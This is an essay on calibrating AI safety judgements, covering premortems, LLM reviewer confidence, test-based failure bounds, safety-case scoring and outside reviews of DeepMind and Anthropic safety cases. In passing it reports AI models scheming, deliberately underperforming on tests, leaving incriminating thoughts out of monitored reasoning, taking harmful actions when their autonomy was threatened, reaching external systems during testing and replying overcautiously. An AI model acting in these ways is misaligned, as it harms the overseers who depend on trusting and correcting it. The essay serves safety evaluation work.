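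Ordinary reviewers were wildly overconfident. The adversarial prompt lowered their estimates, and Kaddour and colleagues checked whether it lowered them in the right places.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Cut for fixes that worked (points) | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Cut for fixes that failed (points) | 12 | 18 | 16 |
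| Discrimination, ordinary → adversarial | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. A reviewer who can't tell them apart scores 0.5.

GPT lowered every estimate by about the same amount, whether or not the fix worked, like the indiscriminate reviewer in the earlier example. Its calibration still improved, but only because its estimates had been far too high. The average gap between stated probability and success rate fell from 42 points to 30.

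Gemini and Claude look more like the discerning reviewer, because their confidence fell more for fixes that failed than for fixes that worked. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a sensible-looking one-line change an 85% chance of working. The adversarial reviewer followed the data further through the program, found that a later step would drop it, and gave the fix 25%, and the fix did fail. A devil's advocate is supposed to lower confidence selectively in this way, but with 100 tasks per model the difference in lost confidence was not significant for either model (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

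The adversarial reviewers also took 23.4 steps on average instead of 12.7, at more than twice the cost, and used them to read code. So the benefit may have come more from the extra evidence than from the hostile attitude. An evaluator might get such evidence by going back to the twelve test reports and looking for weaknesses, but not by only imagining a failure.

Kaddour and colleagues also tried rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates with a formula fitted to the outcomes, which reduced the average calibration gap to 1 point. The formula calibrated the estimates much better than the adversarial prompt did, but fitting it requires a record of which fixes worked, and it can't improve discrimination. The evaluator has no such record for her system, so a critical prompt may be all she can use. With the adversarial prompt, the three models still overestimated success by roughly 20 to 40 points.

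Another result supports listing possible causes of failure before reading the safety case. All three models discriminated slightly better when they saw only the problem than when they also saw the proposed fix and gave it an ordinary review. The differences were not significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts the reviewer from how hard the problem is. A well-written safety case could distract a reviewer in the same way.

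### When a model needs less confidence

All those tasks were hard, and models' overconfidence varies by task. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from law school admission tests, and underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

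In one of the tests, models guessed the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age, and stated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age at death. Michael and colleagues calculated the true probability from official life tables. Five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence, close to the average true probability of 54.2%. Six other models averaged 66.5% confidence, while the true probability averaged 52.8%. An exercise that lowered every estimate by ten percentage points would improve the second group's Brier score by about 0.017 and worsen the first group's by about 0.011. The evaluator would therefore need to know whether a model is overconfident on questions like hers before deciding to make it more cautious.

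A model may also react too strongly to criticism. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' changes of confidence with those of an ideal reasoner who uses Bayes' rule. It reports that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their first answer, and ended up underconfident. A devil's advocate always contradicts the forecast, so if the evaluator assigns that role to a second model, the forecasting model may lose confidence whether or not the criticism is sound.

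Models tend to favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six openly available models were up to 26% more confident in their own answer than in the same answer from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's significantly reduced overconfidence. This is simpler than a premortem because it needs no list of reasons, but it won't always be enough. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, GPT rated its own fixes 23 points higher than other models' fixes, while Gemini preferred GPT's fixes to its own, and every combination was overconfident.

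Even stronger models can struggle to estimate probabilities from evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 judged how likely claims were in light of scientific evidence, and their Brier scores were worse than if they had always answered 50%. Telling models to start from 50%, the actual base rate, helped somewhat, but overall, prompting improved calibration modestly and made discrimination worse. Further training that rewarded accurate probabilities improved both. The paper didn't test premortems, but its results are a reason not to expect a change of wording to make up for a model's poor judgement.

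### Predicting where forecasts will divide

The evaluator could also use a premortem to find out which doubts her estimate depends on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked whether models can name cruxes in advance, meaning the factual questions on which forecasts of an event will disagree.

For each of 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, a small model wrote about 30 forecasts, running its own web searches each time. Another model compared the forecasts in pairs and listed the questions on which they disagreed. Separately, a larger model tried to predict what those questions would be, using 11 prompts run five times each. One prompt was a premortem, in which the model supposed that the consensus forecast had turned out badly wrong, first by being too high and then by being too low. Another was a form of devil's advocacy, in which the model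 made the strongest case for a high probability and then for a low one.

Reber and colleagues drew 25 questions from the predicted list and 25 from the discovered list, and grouped questions that meant the same thing. On average, 39.9% of the groups contained questions from both lists. When they shuffled the labels at random, as if the lists were interchangeable, the figure was 70.9%. So the predicted questions differed systematically from the discovered ones. The shuffled lists still contained real cruxes, so this comparison doesn't show that random guesses would have done better than the model.

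Reber and colleagues pooled the questions from all 11 prompts, so we can't tell from this how well the premortem did, either on its own or compared with the other prompts.

Some of the mismatch probably came from missing information. The predicting model was given only the question's text, while the forecasts drew on web searches. When the question was whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, some forecasts differed over facts about a rival airline's restructuring, which the predictor could have named only if it had learned them in training. But missing search results can't explain the whole finding, because Reber and colleagues found a similar gap for 59 college basketball games, where the predictor was given the same scouting reports used for the forecasts. In the basketball test, 13.4% of the groups contained both kinds of question, compared with 39.2% after shuffling. Vague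 questions explain some of the gap, since asking the model for more specific ones narrowed it by about a third for the basketball games.

For the evaluator, a mismatch could even count in the premortem's favour. Suppose she has a model write 30 forecasts for her system, and all 30 assume that real users will behave like the simulated ones. Comparing the forecasts won't reveal this assumption because they all share it. If a premortem does, Reber and colleagues' method would score it as a miss, because their test measures whether a model can predict disagreement between forecasts. Comparing forecasts and asking for a premortem can reveal different weaknesses, so she has a reason to do both.

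### Listing harms before answering

Another method uses the premortem to change what a model does rather than what it predicts. In *InvThink* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues have a model list the harms its answer could cause, work out their consequences, and then write an answer that avoids them. They tried this both as a prompt and as a training method.

They measured how often models correctly answered multiple-choice questions about safety. They also had three other language models rate, from 1 to 5, how harmful the tested models' replies were when users made unethical requests about medicine, law or finance. Finally, they measured how often models took harmful actions in a simulated company that threatened the models' autonomy or gave them conflicting goals.

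The prompt alone lowered the average harmfulness rating of one model, Qwen-3-8B, from 3.12 to 2.02. Asking the model to think step by step lowered it only to 2.91, and an ordinary safety instruction lowered it to 2.39, so listing harms seems to have helped beyond the effect of thinking in general. However, every request in that test was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored well. Similarly, a team that objected to everything would have found the flaws in the torpedo plan.

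None of these measures tests calibration, because the models gave no estimates of how likely they were to cause harm. Like the cadets with their rope, they could act on the dangers they had listed, and a false alarm might lead to nothing worse than an overcautious reply. A reviewer of a model trained this way would still have to estimate the probability of harm herself. The fully trained versions took no harmful actions in 100 simulated trials, but Kim and colleagues calculate that the true rate could still be 3%.

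## How much can a few passed tests say about safety?

The 3% that Kim and colleagues calculated from 100 clean trials comes from a standard formula, which the evaluator can apply to her own tests. Count a test as a failure if the system causes serious harm in it. If the failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

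$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of happening.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Expected failure rate (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 7.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.33% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.003% |

To get the bound down to 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 clean tests.

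The last column gives a best guess instead of a bound. The formula is 1/(*n* + 2), which assumes a uniform prior, meaning that before the tests she thought every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After 30 clean tests, the best guess is 1/32, or 3.1%. A uniform prior is an odd starting point for a finished product, because it implies that she expected half of all tests to fail. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 1.6%, so her best guess after 30 clean tests still depends heavily on what she assumed before running any.

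Both columns also assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Thirty rewordings of the same question are not thirty independent tests.

### From single tests to a year of use

The evaluator has to forecast a whole year, during which people may use the system thousands of times. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a period without failures shows about software that has to be extremely reliable. Suppose that the failure rate is constant and that someone starts with no opinion about it. After watching the system run for a time $t_0$ without failing, they should give it a probability of

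$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

of running for a further time $t$ without failing. After one clean year, the chance of another is 50%. By the same formula, a 75% chance of a clean year takes three clean years of testing, and a 90% chance takes nine. Unless the evaluator's twelve tests were extraordinarily long, neither of her estimates can have come from the tests alone. Most of her 90% must come from other things she believes about the system.

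The gap is far larger for airliners. A common requirement for their critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. According to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), testing for that long would take around 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, it would take well over a century. Regulators can still certify airliners because they have other information besides the tests, and the aircraft's safety record has justified this.

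Nearly all the confidence in the system has to come from that other information. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants a system with an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand. To believe after the test that the system meets this standard, that person essentially has to believe it beforehand.

A developer's track record can be a source of such a belief, but it rarely supports a strong one. If a development method has succeeded on all five of its previous projects, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, its chance of succeeding on the next is 6/7, by the rule behind the 1/32. A 1 in 7 chance of failure is high for anything dangerous. The estimate also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. They found that combining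 a good track record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

If the developer changes the system to address the evaluator's seven causes of harm, her twelve passes come from the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the system. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterwards. So the evaluator's test evidence may have become weaker even though her estimate rose to 88% after she heard about the seven proposed fixes.

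### When the tests may not resemble real use

All these calculations assume that the tests represent real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

The evaluator can include this doubt in her estimate. Suppose that she has 30 clean tests, which imply a failure rate of 3.1% if they represent real use. If they don't, she guesses that the rate is 20%. If she is 90% sure that they do, her overall estimate is

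$$0.9 \times 3.1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 4.8\%$$

If she is only 60% sure, it is 9.9%. The table also shows what happens if she doubles her guess of 20%, or runs 30,000 clean tests of the same kind instead of 30.

| Probability that the tests represent real use | Failure rate if they don't | Estimate after 30 clean tests | Estimate after 30,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
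| 60% | 20% | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| 90% | 40% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| 60% | 40% | 17.9% | 16.0% |

With 30,000 clean tests, almost all the remaining risk comes from the first two columns, which no test has measured. A premortem affects these same two inputs. An objection about how real users behave lowers the first, and a vivid account of what they did may raise the second.

A premortem can easily change these estimates by too much. To justify lowering her probability that the tests are representative from 90% to 60%, she needs an objection that she would be six times as likely to find if the tests were unrepresentative as if they were representative. The discerning reviewer described earlier found objections with a likelihood ratio of only 3.5, which would lower the 90% to 72% and raise the estimated failure rate to just under 8%. The indiscriminate reviewer's objections should leave the estimated failure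 rate at about 5%.

The evaluator may get more from her objection by using it to choose the next test. Suppose she is 60% sure that her 30 tests were representative of real use, and she then runs ten more with real users, all of which pass. The chance of ten more passes was 76% if the earlier tests were representative, but only 11% if they weren't and the failure rate in real use is 20%. She should therefore become 91% sure that the earlier tests were representative, and her estimated failure rate should fall from 9.9% to 3.9%. Running 30,000 simulated tests instead would have reduced it only to 8.0%. The calculation slightly overstates the trial's benefit because it treats her guess of 20% as exact, but the trial would still provide evidence about whether the earlier tests were representative, which the simulator can't.

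### Confidence in a whole argument

A safety case may depend on many claims like "the tests represent real use". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined how quickly small doubts about such claims add up. They applied Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety arguments, to an expanded fragment of a published template for arguing that an AI system lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks.

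The fragment supports the claim that if a new kind of cyberattack appears, the developer will detect it and take the AI offline within seven days. This depends on three smaller claims: monitoring will detect the attack within one day, staff will update the safety case within five days, and the system will go offline within one more day. Each claim needs good evidence and an assumption that connects the evidence to the claim, which makes six components. The seventh is the assumption that the three steps follow one another without delay.

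One of the connecting assumptions is that a test of the emergency shutdown reflected real conditions. Barrett and colleagues attach a defeater to it, a specific doubt that would undermine the argument if it held. The doubt is that managers under pressure to keep the system online might not follow the shutdown procedure.

They calculated overall confidence in two ways. The product method multiplies the probabilities of the components. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts, where the doubt about a component is 1 minus its probability, and subtracts the total from 1. If all seven components have the same probability $p$, an overall confidence of 95% requires

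$$p^7 = 0.95 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.9927 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1 - 7(1-p) = 0.95 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.9929$$

Either way, each component needs about 99.3%, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case.

| Confidence in each of seven components | Overall, product | Overall, sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

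With made-up but not absurd probabilities of between 60% and 90%, the product method gave 17%. The other method subtracts the total of the doubts from 100%. The doubts added up to 150%, so the result was −50%, which Barrett and colleagues rounded up to zero.

The product method assumes that the claims are independent. Suppose two claims each have a 90% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that both are true is 81%. If a single cause would make both false, and nothing else could make either false, the chance is 90%. If they are never false together, it is 80%. The sum of doubts gives this worst case of 80%, so it is a safe lower bound however the claims are related. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that this bound also assumes independence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, correctly describe it as applying to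 correlated claims too.

Claims in a safety case often share causes of failure. In the fragment, the same team and budget might be responsible for monitoring attacks and shutting the system down. If an argument needs all its claims to be true, shared causes make the product of their probabilities too pessimistic. For backups, however, assuming independence is too optimistic. Two independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will fail together 1% of the time, but if they always fail for the same reason, they will fail together 10% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, so that one version could work where another failed. This helped much less than independent failures would have allowed, partly because some inputs were difficult for every team. An evaluator who relies on two safeguards should therefore use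 a premortem to look for one cause that would defeat both.

### Asking a panel of language models

Someone still has to supply the probabilities for the components. In the Delphi method, experts make separate forecasts, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, instead of experts. They divided 40 roles among the copies, such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst, and ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points. The final estimate was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds, although a copy can give a similar wrong answer every time.

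To test the procedure, they gave the panel 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had opened after the model's training data ended and whose answers were now known. The panel's forecasts were less extreme than the site's human forecasts. The panel also had a better calibration score, even though the human forecasters could draw on six months or more of later news.

The result is encouraging, but a panel that can't tell more likely events from less likely ones can be well calibrated if it stays close to the base rate. Also, the questions were about world events, whose outcomes eventually become public.

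The panel then estimated how likely eight doubts about the cyber safety case were to hold. Seven got estimates between 62% and 73%, while the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning, got 19%. Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times, and the standard deviation for each doubt was only four to seven points. They count this consistency as an advantage, and another reviewer could indeed reproduce the estimates. But copies of one model can also agree because they share the same mistakes. Since the first seven estimates are so close, the panel may assign a similar probability to any doubt that sounds reasonable. Barrett and colleagues could have tested this by including doubts they knew to be unfounded.

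### Should confidence be a number?

Many safety specialists would object to calculating confidence in safety at all. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument. The inventors had usually supported their technique with a single example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway looked for implausible answers, often by altering these examples, and found them for nine of the twelve techniques. They conclude that such techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to decide whether a critical system should go into service. Practitioners also seem sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 took a negative view of quantitative methods and one a positive view.

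In *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argued that no single measurement could capture confidence in a safety case. They have stopped recommending the product and the sum of doubts for general use since Barrett and colleagues' study. With both methods, every extra claim that is less than certain lowers total confidence, even if the developer added it to make the argument more careful. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method uses different formulas depending on how the claims support the conclusion, so two different kinds of evidence for the same claim can raise confidence in it.

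They still think numbers can be useful. They mention that officials understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. They also give an opposing example, the *Challenger* disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low while engineers had serious concerns that they hadn't put into numbers. They say their new method escapes Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. That is an improvement, but the main objection is still that nobody has compared the results of such calculations with what happened to real systems.

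This objection applies more strongly to a number calculated from dozens of guesses than to a number stated directly. Even Barrett and colleagues accept that the totals are useful mainly for comparisons, such as which doubt matters most. The evaluator can make such comparisons without trusting any of the totals. In the example with 30 tests, her doubt about whether they represented real use mattered more than how many she had run, and it would still have done so if her guess of 20% should have been 15% or 30%. If she then approves the system without stating a probability, she has still judged that the risk is low enough, but nobody can score that judgement later.

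## What happens when reviewers try to refute a safety case?

An evaluator who distrusts every calculated total can still ask which claim in the safety case is most likely to be wrong. A specific doubt about a claim, such as the worry that managers might ignore the shutdown procedure, is called a defeater. Some defeaters are reasons to think that a claim is false. For example, a drill that took nine days counts against the developer's claim that staff can take the system offline within seven. Others are only reasons to doubt the evidence. A drill that took five days is weak evidence for the same claim if the staff knew it was coming.

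Any cause of failure from a premortem could become a defeater once someone finds the claim it threatens. Suppose the evaluator has written that a thief steals the users' records. If the developer claims that outsiders cannot reach those records, the evaluator can examine the evidence for that claim. If the safety case never mentions the records, the developer either overlooked this kind of harm or left it out deliberately, and the evaluator can ask which.

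A counter-case is a full argument, with its own evidence, that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. It resembles devil's advocacy in which the advocate builds a rival explanation instead of listing flaws. But an advocate who argues that the system will cause harm gives the evaluator a reason to expect harm, whereas a counter-case may only remove the developer's reasons for expecting safety. Suppose the evaluator thought a safe year was 85% likely before reading the safety case and 90% likely afterwards. If a counter-case then refutes the whole argument, she should go back to about 85%. She should go lower only if the counter-case also contains evidence of danger, or if she expected a developer with a safe system to have argued better.

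### Trying to show that a system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her complaint about confirmation bias, which is that developers presume their system is safe enough, look for evidence that it is, and tend to ignore other evidence. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins cite Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) for the stronger suggestion that safety cases can do harm, even ignoring their cost. They think some criticisms of safety cases rest on false premises, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible.

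An outside reviewer can have the same bias. *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, argues that reviewers are as biased as the people who write the cases, and favours fixed rules based on past experience. The claim about reviewers seems plausible given the research on explanation, since a reviewer who follows the developer's reasoning from start to finish has spent hours explaining why the system is safe.

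Leveson's remedy is for reviewers to try to show that the system is *not* safe. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommended outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws. Experiments by Lord and colleagues offer some support, because considering the opposite reduced bias more than an instruction to be fair did. But every long argument has some faults, so a reviewer told to look for them will find some whether or not the system is safe.

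Suppose a reviewer attacks a safety case from six directions and calls it unsound if any attack succeeds. Suppose also that each attack has the discerning reviewer's success rates, 70% against an unsound case and 20% against a sound one, and that the attacks succeed or fail independently. At least one will succeed against 99.9% of unsound cases, but also against 74% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.35, compared with 3.5 for a single successful attack. If 10% of cases are unsound, at least one success in six raises the probability that this case is unsound only to 13%.

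The objection is a good reason not to treat every review that finds a flaw as a refutation. Looking for flaws is still useful, because a reviewer can learn a lot from how serious they are and from whether she would expect the same flaws in the safety case for a safe system.

### Six reviewers and one safety case

Six people applied Leveson's advice to a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model in 2025, and described their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026). DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It said a model could cause such harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and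 how people are using it. Gemini had done badly on tests of each.

The reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total, and had little contact with DeepMind. Each began by reading the safety case alone and writing down doubts. Together, these lists contained many of the concerns the team later developed. Reviewers with more experience of AI, testing and safety work spotted more concerns. This fits the idea that premortems need domain knowledge, but six people's impressions are weak evidence.

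When the team reread their first lists at the end, they found some significant points that their structured work had not addressed. One was that DeepMind had tested whether the model could scheme but not how inclined it was to. Another was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. An evaluator should keep her first list and reread it before she finishes, because a more methodical analysis can lose good objections as well as add them.

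The search for risk pathways was the part of the review closest to a premortem. The reviewers started from severe harm and worked out how a model used inside Google might cause it. They wanted to know how much evidence to demand and whether a model would need both stealth and awareness to be harmful. In some pathways it needed neither. For example, an employee might mistakenly give a model far too much access, which could lead to harm even if the model failed every test of both capabilities. The team brainstormed these pathways as a group, although they advise other reviewers to think alone before discussing.

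Two members then went through DeepMind's argument claim by claim, each taking one branch and criticising the other's work. DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of the 20 defeaters in the reviewers' published list. That counts in its favour, but the reviewers complained that it had neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

One of DeepMind's premises was that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers looked for counter-examples in history and found software failures that caused large losses without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight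 Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

The CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker example, because its loss was less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Both were also accidents, while DeepMind's reasoning was mainly about deliberate sabotage, so DeepMind could keep much of its argument by narrowing the claim. One counter-example is enough to refute "cannot", but the evaluator also needs to know how often such failures happen, and companies release a vast number of updates without crashing millions of computers.

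The reviewers also weighed DeepMind's test results. For each claim, they asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, that is, whether the likelihood ratio was above 1.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on those tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
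| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails those tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The evidence supported claims about the test results better than claims about what the model could do in use. DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine of them required the model to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. DeepMind also mostly tested the model on its own. In real use it might have tools, a memory and a prompt that describes its surroundings in detail, which could supply some of the awareness it didn't show in the tests.

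### What the counter-cases add

The team then wrote three counter-cases. In the first, they argued that DeepMind's tests could not show that the model lacked the two capabilities, partly because a model might deliberately underperform. In the second, they objected that DeepMind had relied on human oversight without specifying who would check the model's work or how quickly they could stop it. In the third, they argued that testing a product is never enough without evidence about the organisation and process behind it.

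Some of these arguments, such as the point about the nine similar tests, are specific to DeepMind's safety case, but others would apply to almost any AI model. A team could use the third counter-case, with only the names changed, against every developer that relied mainly on testing, and the reviewers say that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. They may be right that all such safety cases deserve less confidence, and if so, the argument improves calibration. But it can't improve resolution, because it gives a regulator no reason to worry about one model more than another.

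The first counter-case also has six parts, any one of which is meant to be enough if it is strong. The earlier calculation shows why that structure needs care. Building a case against something may also affect how people describe the evidence. When the reviewers weighed the results outside the counter-case, they treated two of the five stealth tests as providing little information about stealth. In the counter-case, they counted the same two tests as weak evidence *against* DeepMind's claim. The difference is small, but it is the sort that an advocate's bias would produce, so someone who did not write the counter-case should rate its evidence.

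The reviewers chose not to publish numerical likelihoods because they considered the numbers too subjective and the pieces of evidence too closely related. They also thought the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two members who weighed the evidence said the exercise helped them think, but they did not find its outputs directly useful. These are fair reasons, but without the numbers readers can't tell whether "weak" means a likelihood ratio of 1.2 or 3. An evaluator who starts at 90% would end up at about 92% with a ratio of 1.2 and about 96% with a ratio of 3.

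The review also can't be scored against an outcome. The reviewers argued only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. They never predicted that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm, so the absence of such harm would not prove them wrong. They were unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or had published it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a real deployment decision. The review shows that four person-months of organised criticism can produce specific, checkable objections, but it can't show whether those objections made anyone's probability more accurate.

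### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several risk reports by the AI developer Anthropic. It set out to assess Anthropic's arguments rather than to refute them, and it had much better access than the DeepMind reviewers did. It judged separately whether the argument was good and whether the conclusion was true.

| METR's review | Did the report support its conclusion? | Did METR accept the conclusion? |
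|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes, with some weak points | Yes |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Partly; several claims needed more evidence | Yes |
| May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 automating research | No | Yes, because of other evidence |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded each problem in Anthropic's report as minor, significant or critical, with critical reserved for problems likely to change the conclusion. An earlier draft of the report had 17 minor and 6 significant problems, and the final version had 9 and 3. Despite the problems in both versions, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low.

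The number of issues fell after Anthropic improved its report, but the models were the same. Similarly, in the March 2026 review, METR removed two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic revised its report, although Claude Opus 4.6 was no safer than it had been three weeks earlier. An evaluator who raises her probability of a safe year whenever the developer answers an objection might be rewarding better writing. She should raise it only if an answer contains something she didn't know about the system.

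METR's 2025 review includes a good example of such an answer. It concerned the reasoning a model writes before it replies, which people can monitor for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR obtained a new fact by asking, which a premortem can't do by itself.

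The March review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), shows how weak evidence can look stronger in a summary. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. It reported that none of 16 staff believed the model could soon do so. Five of the 16 had initially said this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up might also have put pressure on them.

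METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence, but weeks of use are a short test for sabotage, which Anthropic defined as actions that contribute to *later* catastrophes. Such actions might leave no visible sign for months.

In the third review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research, partly because of the staff survey. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. METR kept its criticism of Anthropic's argument in an updated version, *Review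 of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). An evaluator who refutes an argument should therefore consider what else she knows before she rejects its conclusion.

METR accepted the conclusion in all three reviews, which partly counters the objection that fault-finders always reject what they review. But all three conclusions may well have been true, so we can't tell from these reviews whether METR would reject a false one. METR's judgements are also no easier to score than those of the DeepMind reviewers, because "very low" isn't a number.

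### Do the laboratory findings carry over?

Researchers have run some experiments on safety cases, but these may not measure what an evaluator needs to know. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) tested whether a safety case's notation affects how people structure the argument, not whether reviewers judge it accurately. Habli and colleagues found almost no research on whether safety case methods work as their supporters claim. We therefore have to ask how far findings from quizzes and forecasting tournaments apply to safety cases.

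In the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues, much of the improvement came from people answering more quiz questions correctly. That part of the benefit is the least likely to carry over to safety reviews, because a reviewer can't recall how a new system will behave next year as she might recall the answer to a quiz question. The drop in confidence is more likely to carry over, but it helps only if the reviewer was overconfident.

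Severe harm should also be much rarer than a wrong answer in a quiz. Taking ten points off a confidence of 75% may be a reasonable correction, but taking ten points off 99.9% raises the estimated risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10. Forecasts of rare harms are hard to score as well. If 100 systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing severe harm, there is a 90% chance that none of them will. If the true risk is twice as high, that chance is still 82%. In either case, a forecast of zero risk would usually get the best Brier score.

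Reviewers may benefit from having more time. The quiz-takers spent about three minutes on a question, while a review team can spend months checking whether its objections are true. But a reviewer who spends months building a counter-case may also come to believe it too strongly, as people do after explaining an outcome for only a few minutes.

Reviewers rarely get feedback on their estimates of catastrophic risk, but they can get some from smaller incidents. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. A reviewer who had estimated the probability of this beforehand could have scored her estimate against the outcome. Bad scores on such incidents would be a reason to doubt her judgement about catastrophes, though good scores wouldn't prove it sound.

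Finally, quiz-takers have little reason to care which answer is right, whereas developers want approval and reviewers have their own interests. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's March review, though METR reports only one small change, made to protect confidential information. A reviewer who depends on a developer for access may be reluctant to object, and one who wants attention may object too much. Outside review also isn't guaranteed. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that could request an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 report had not done so.

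### A procedure that someone could test

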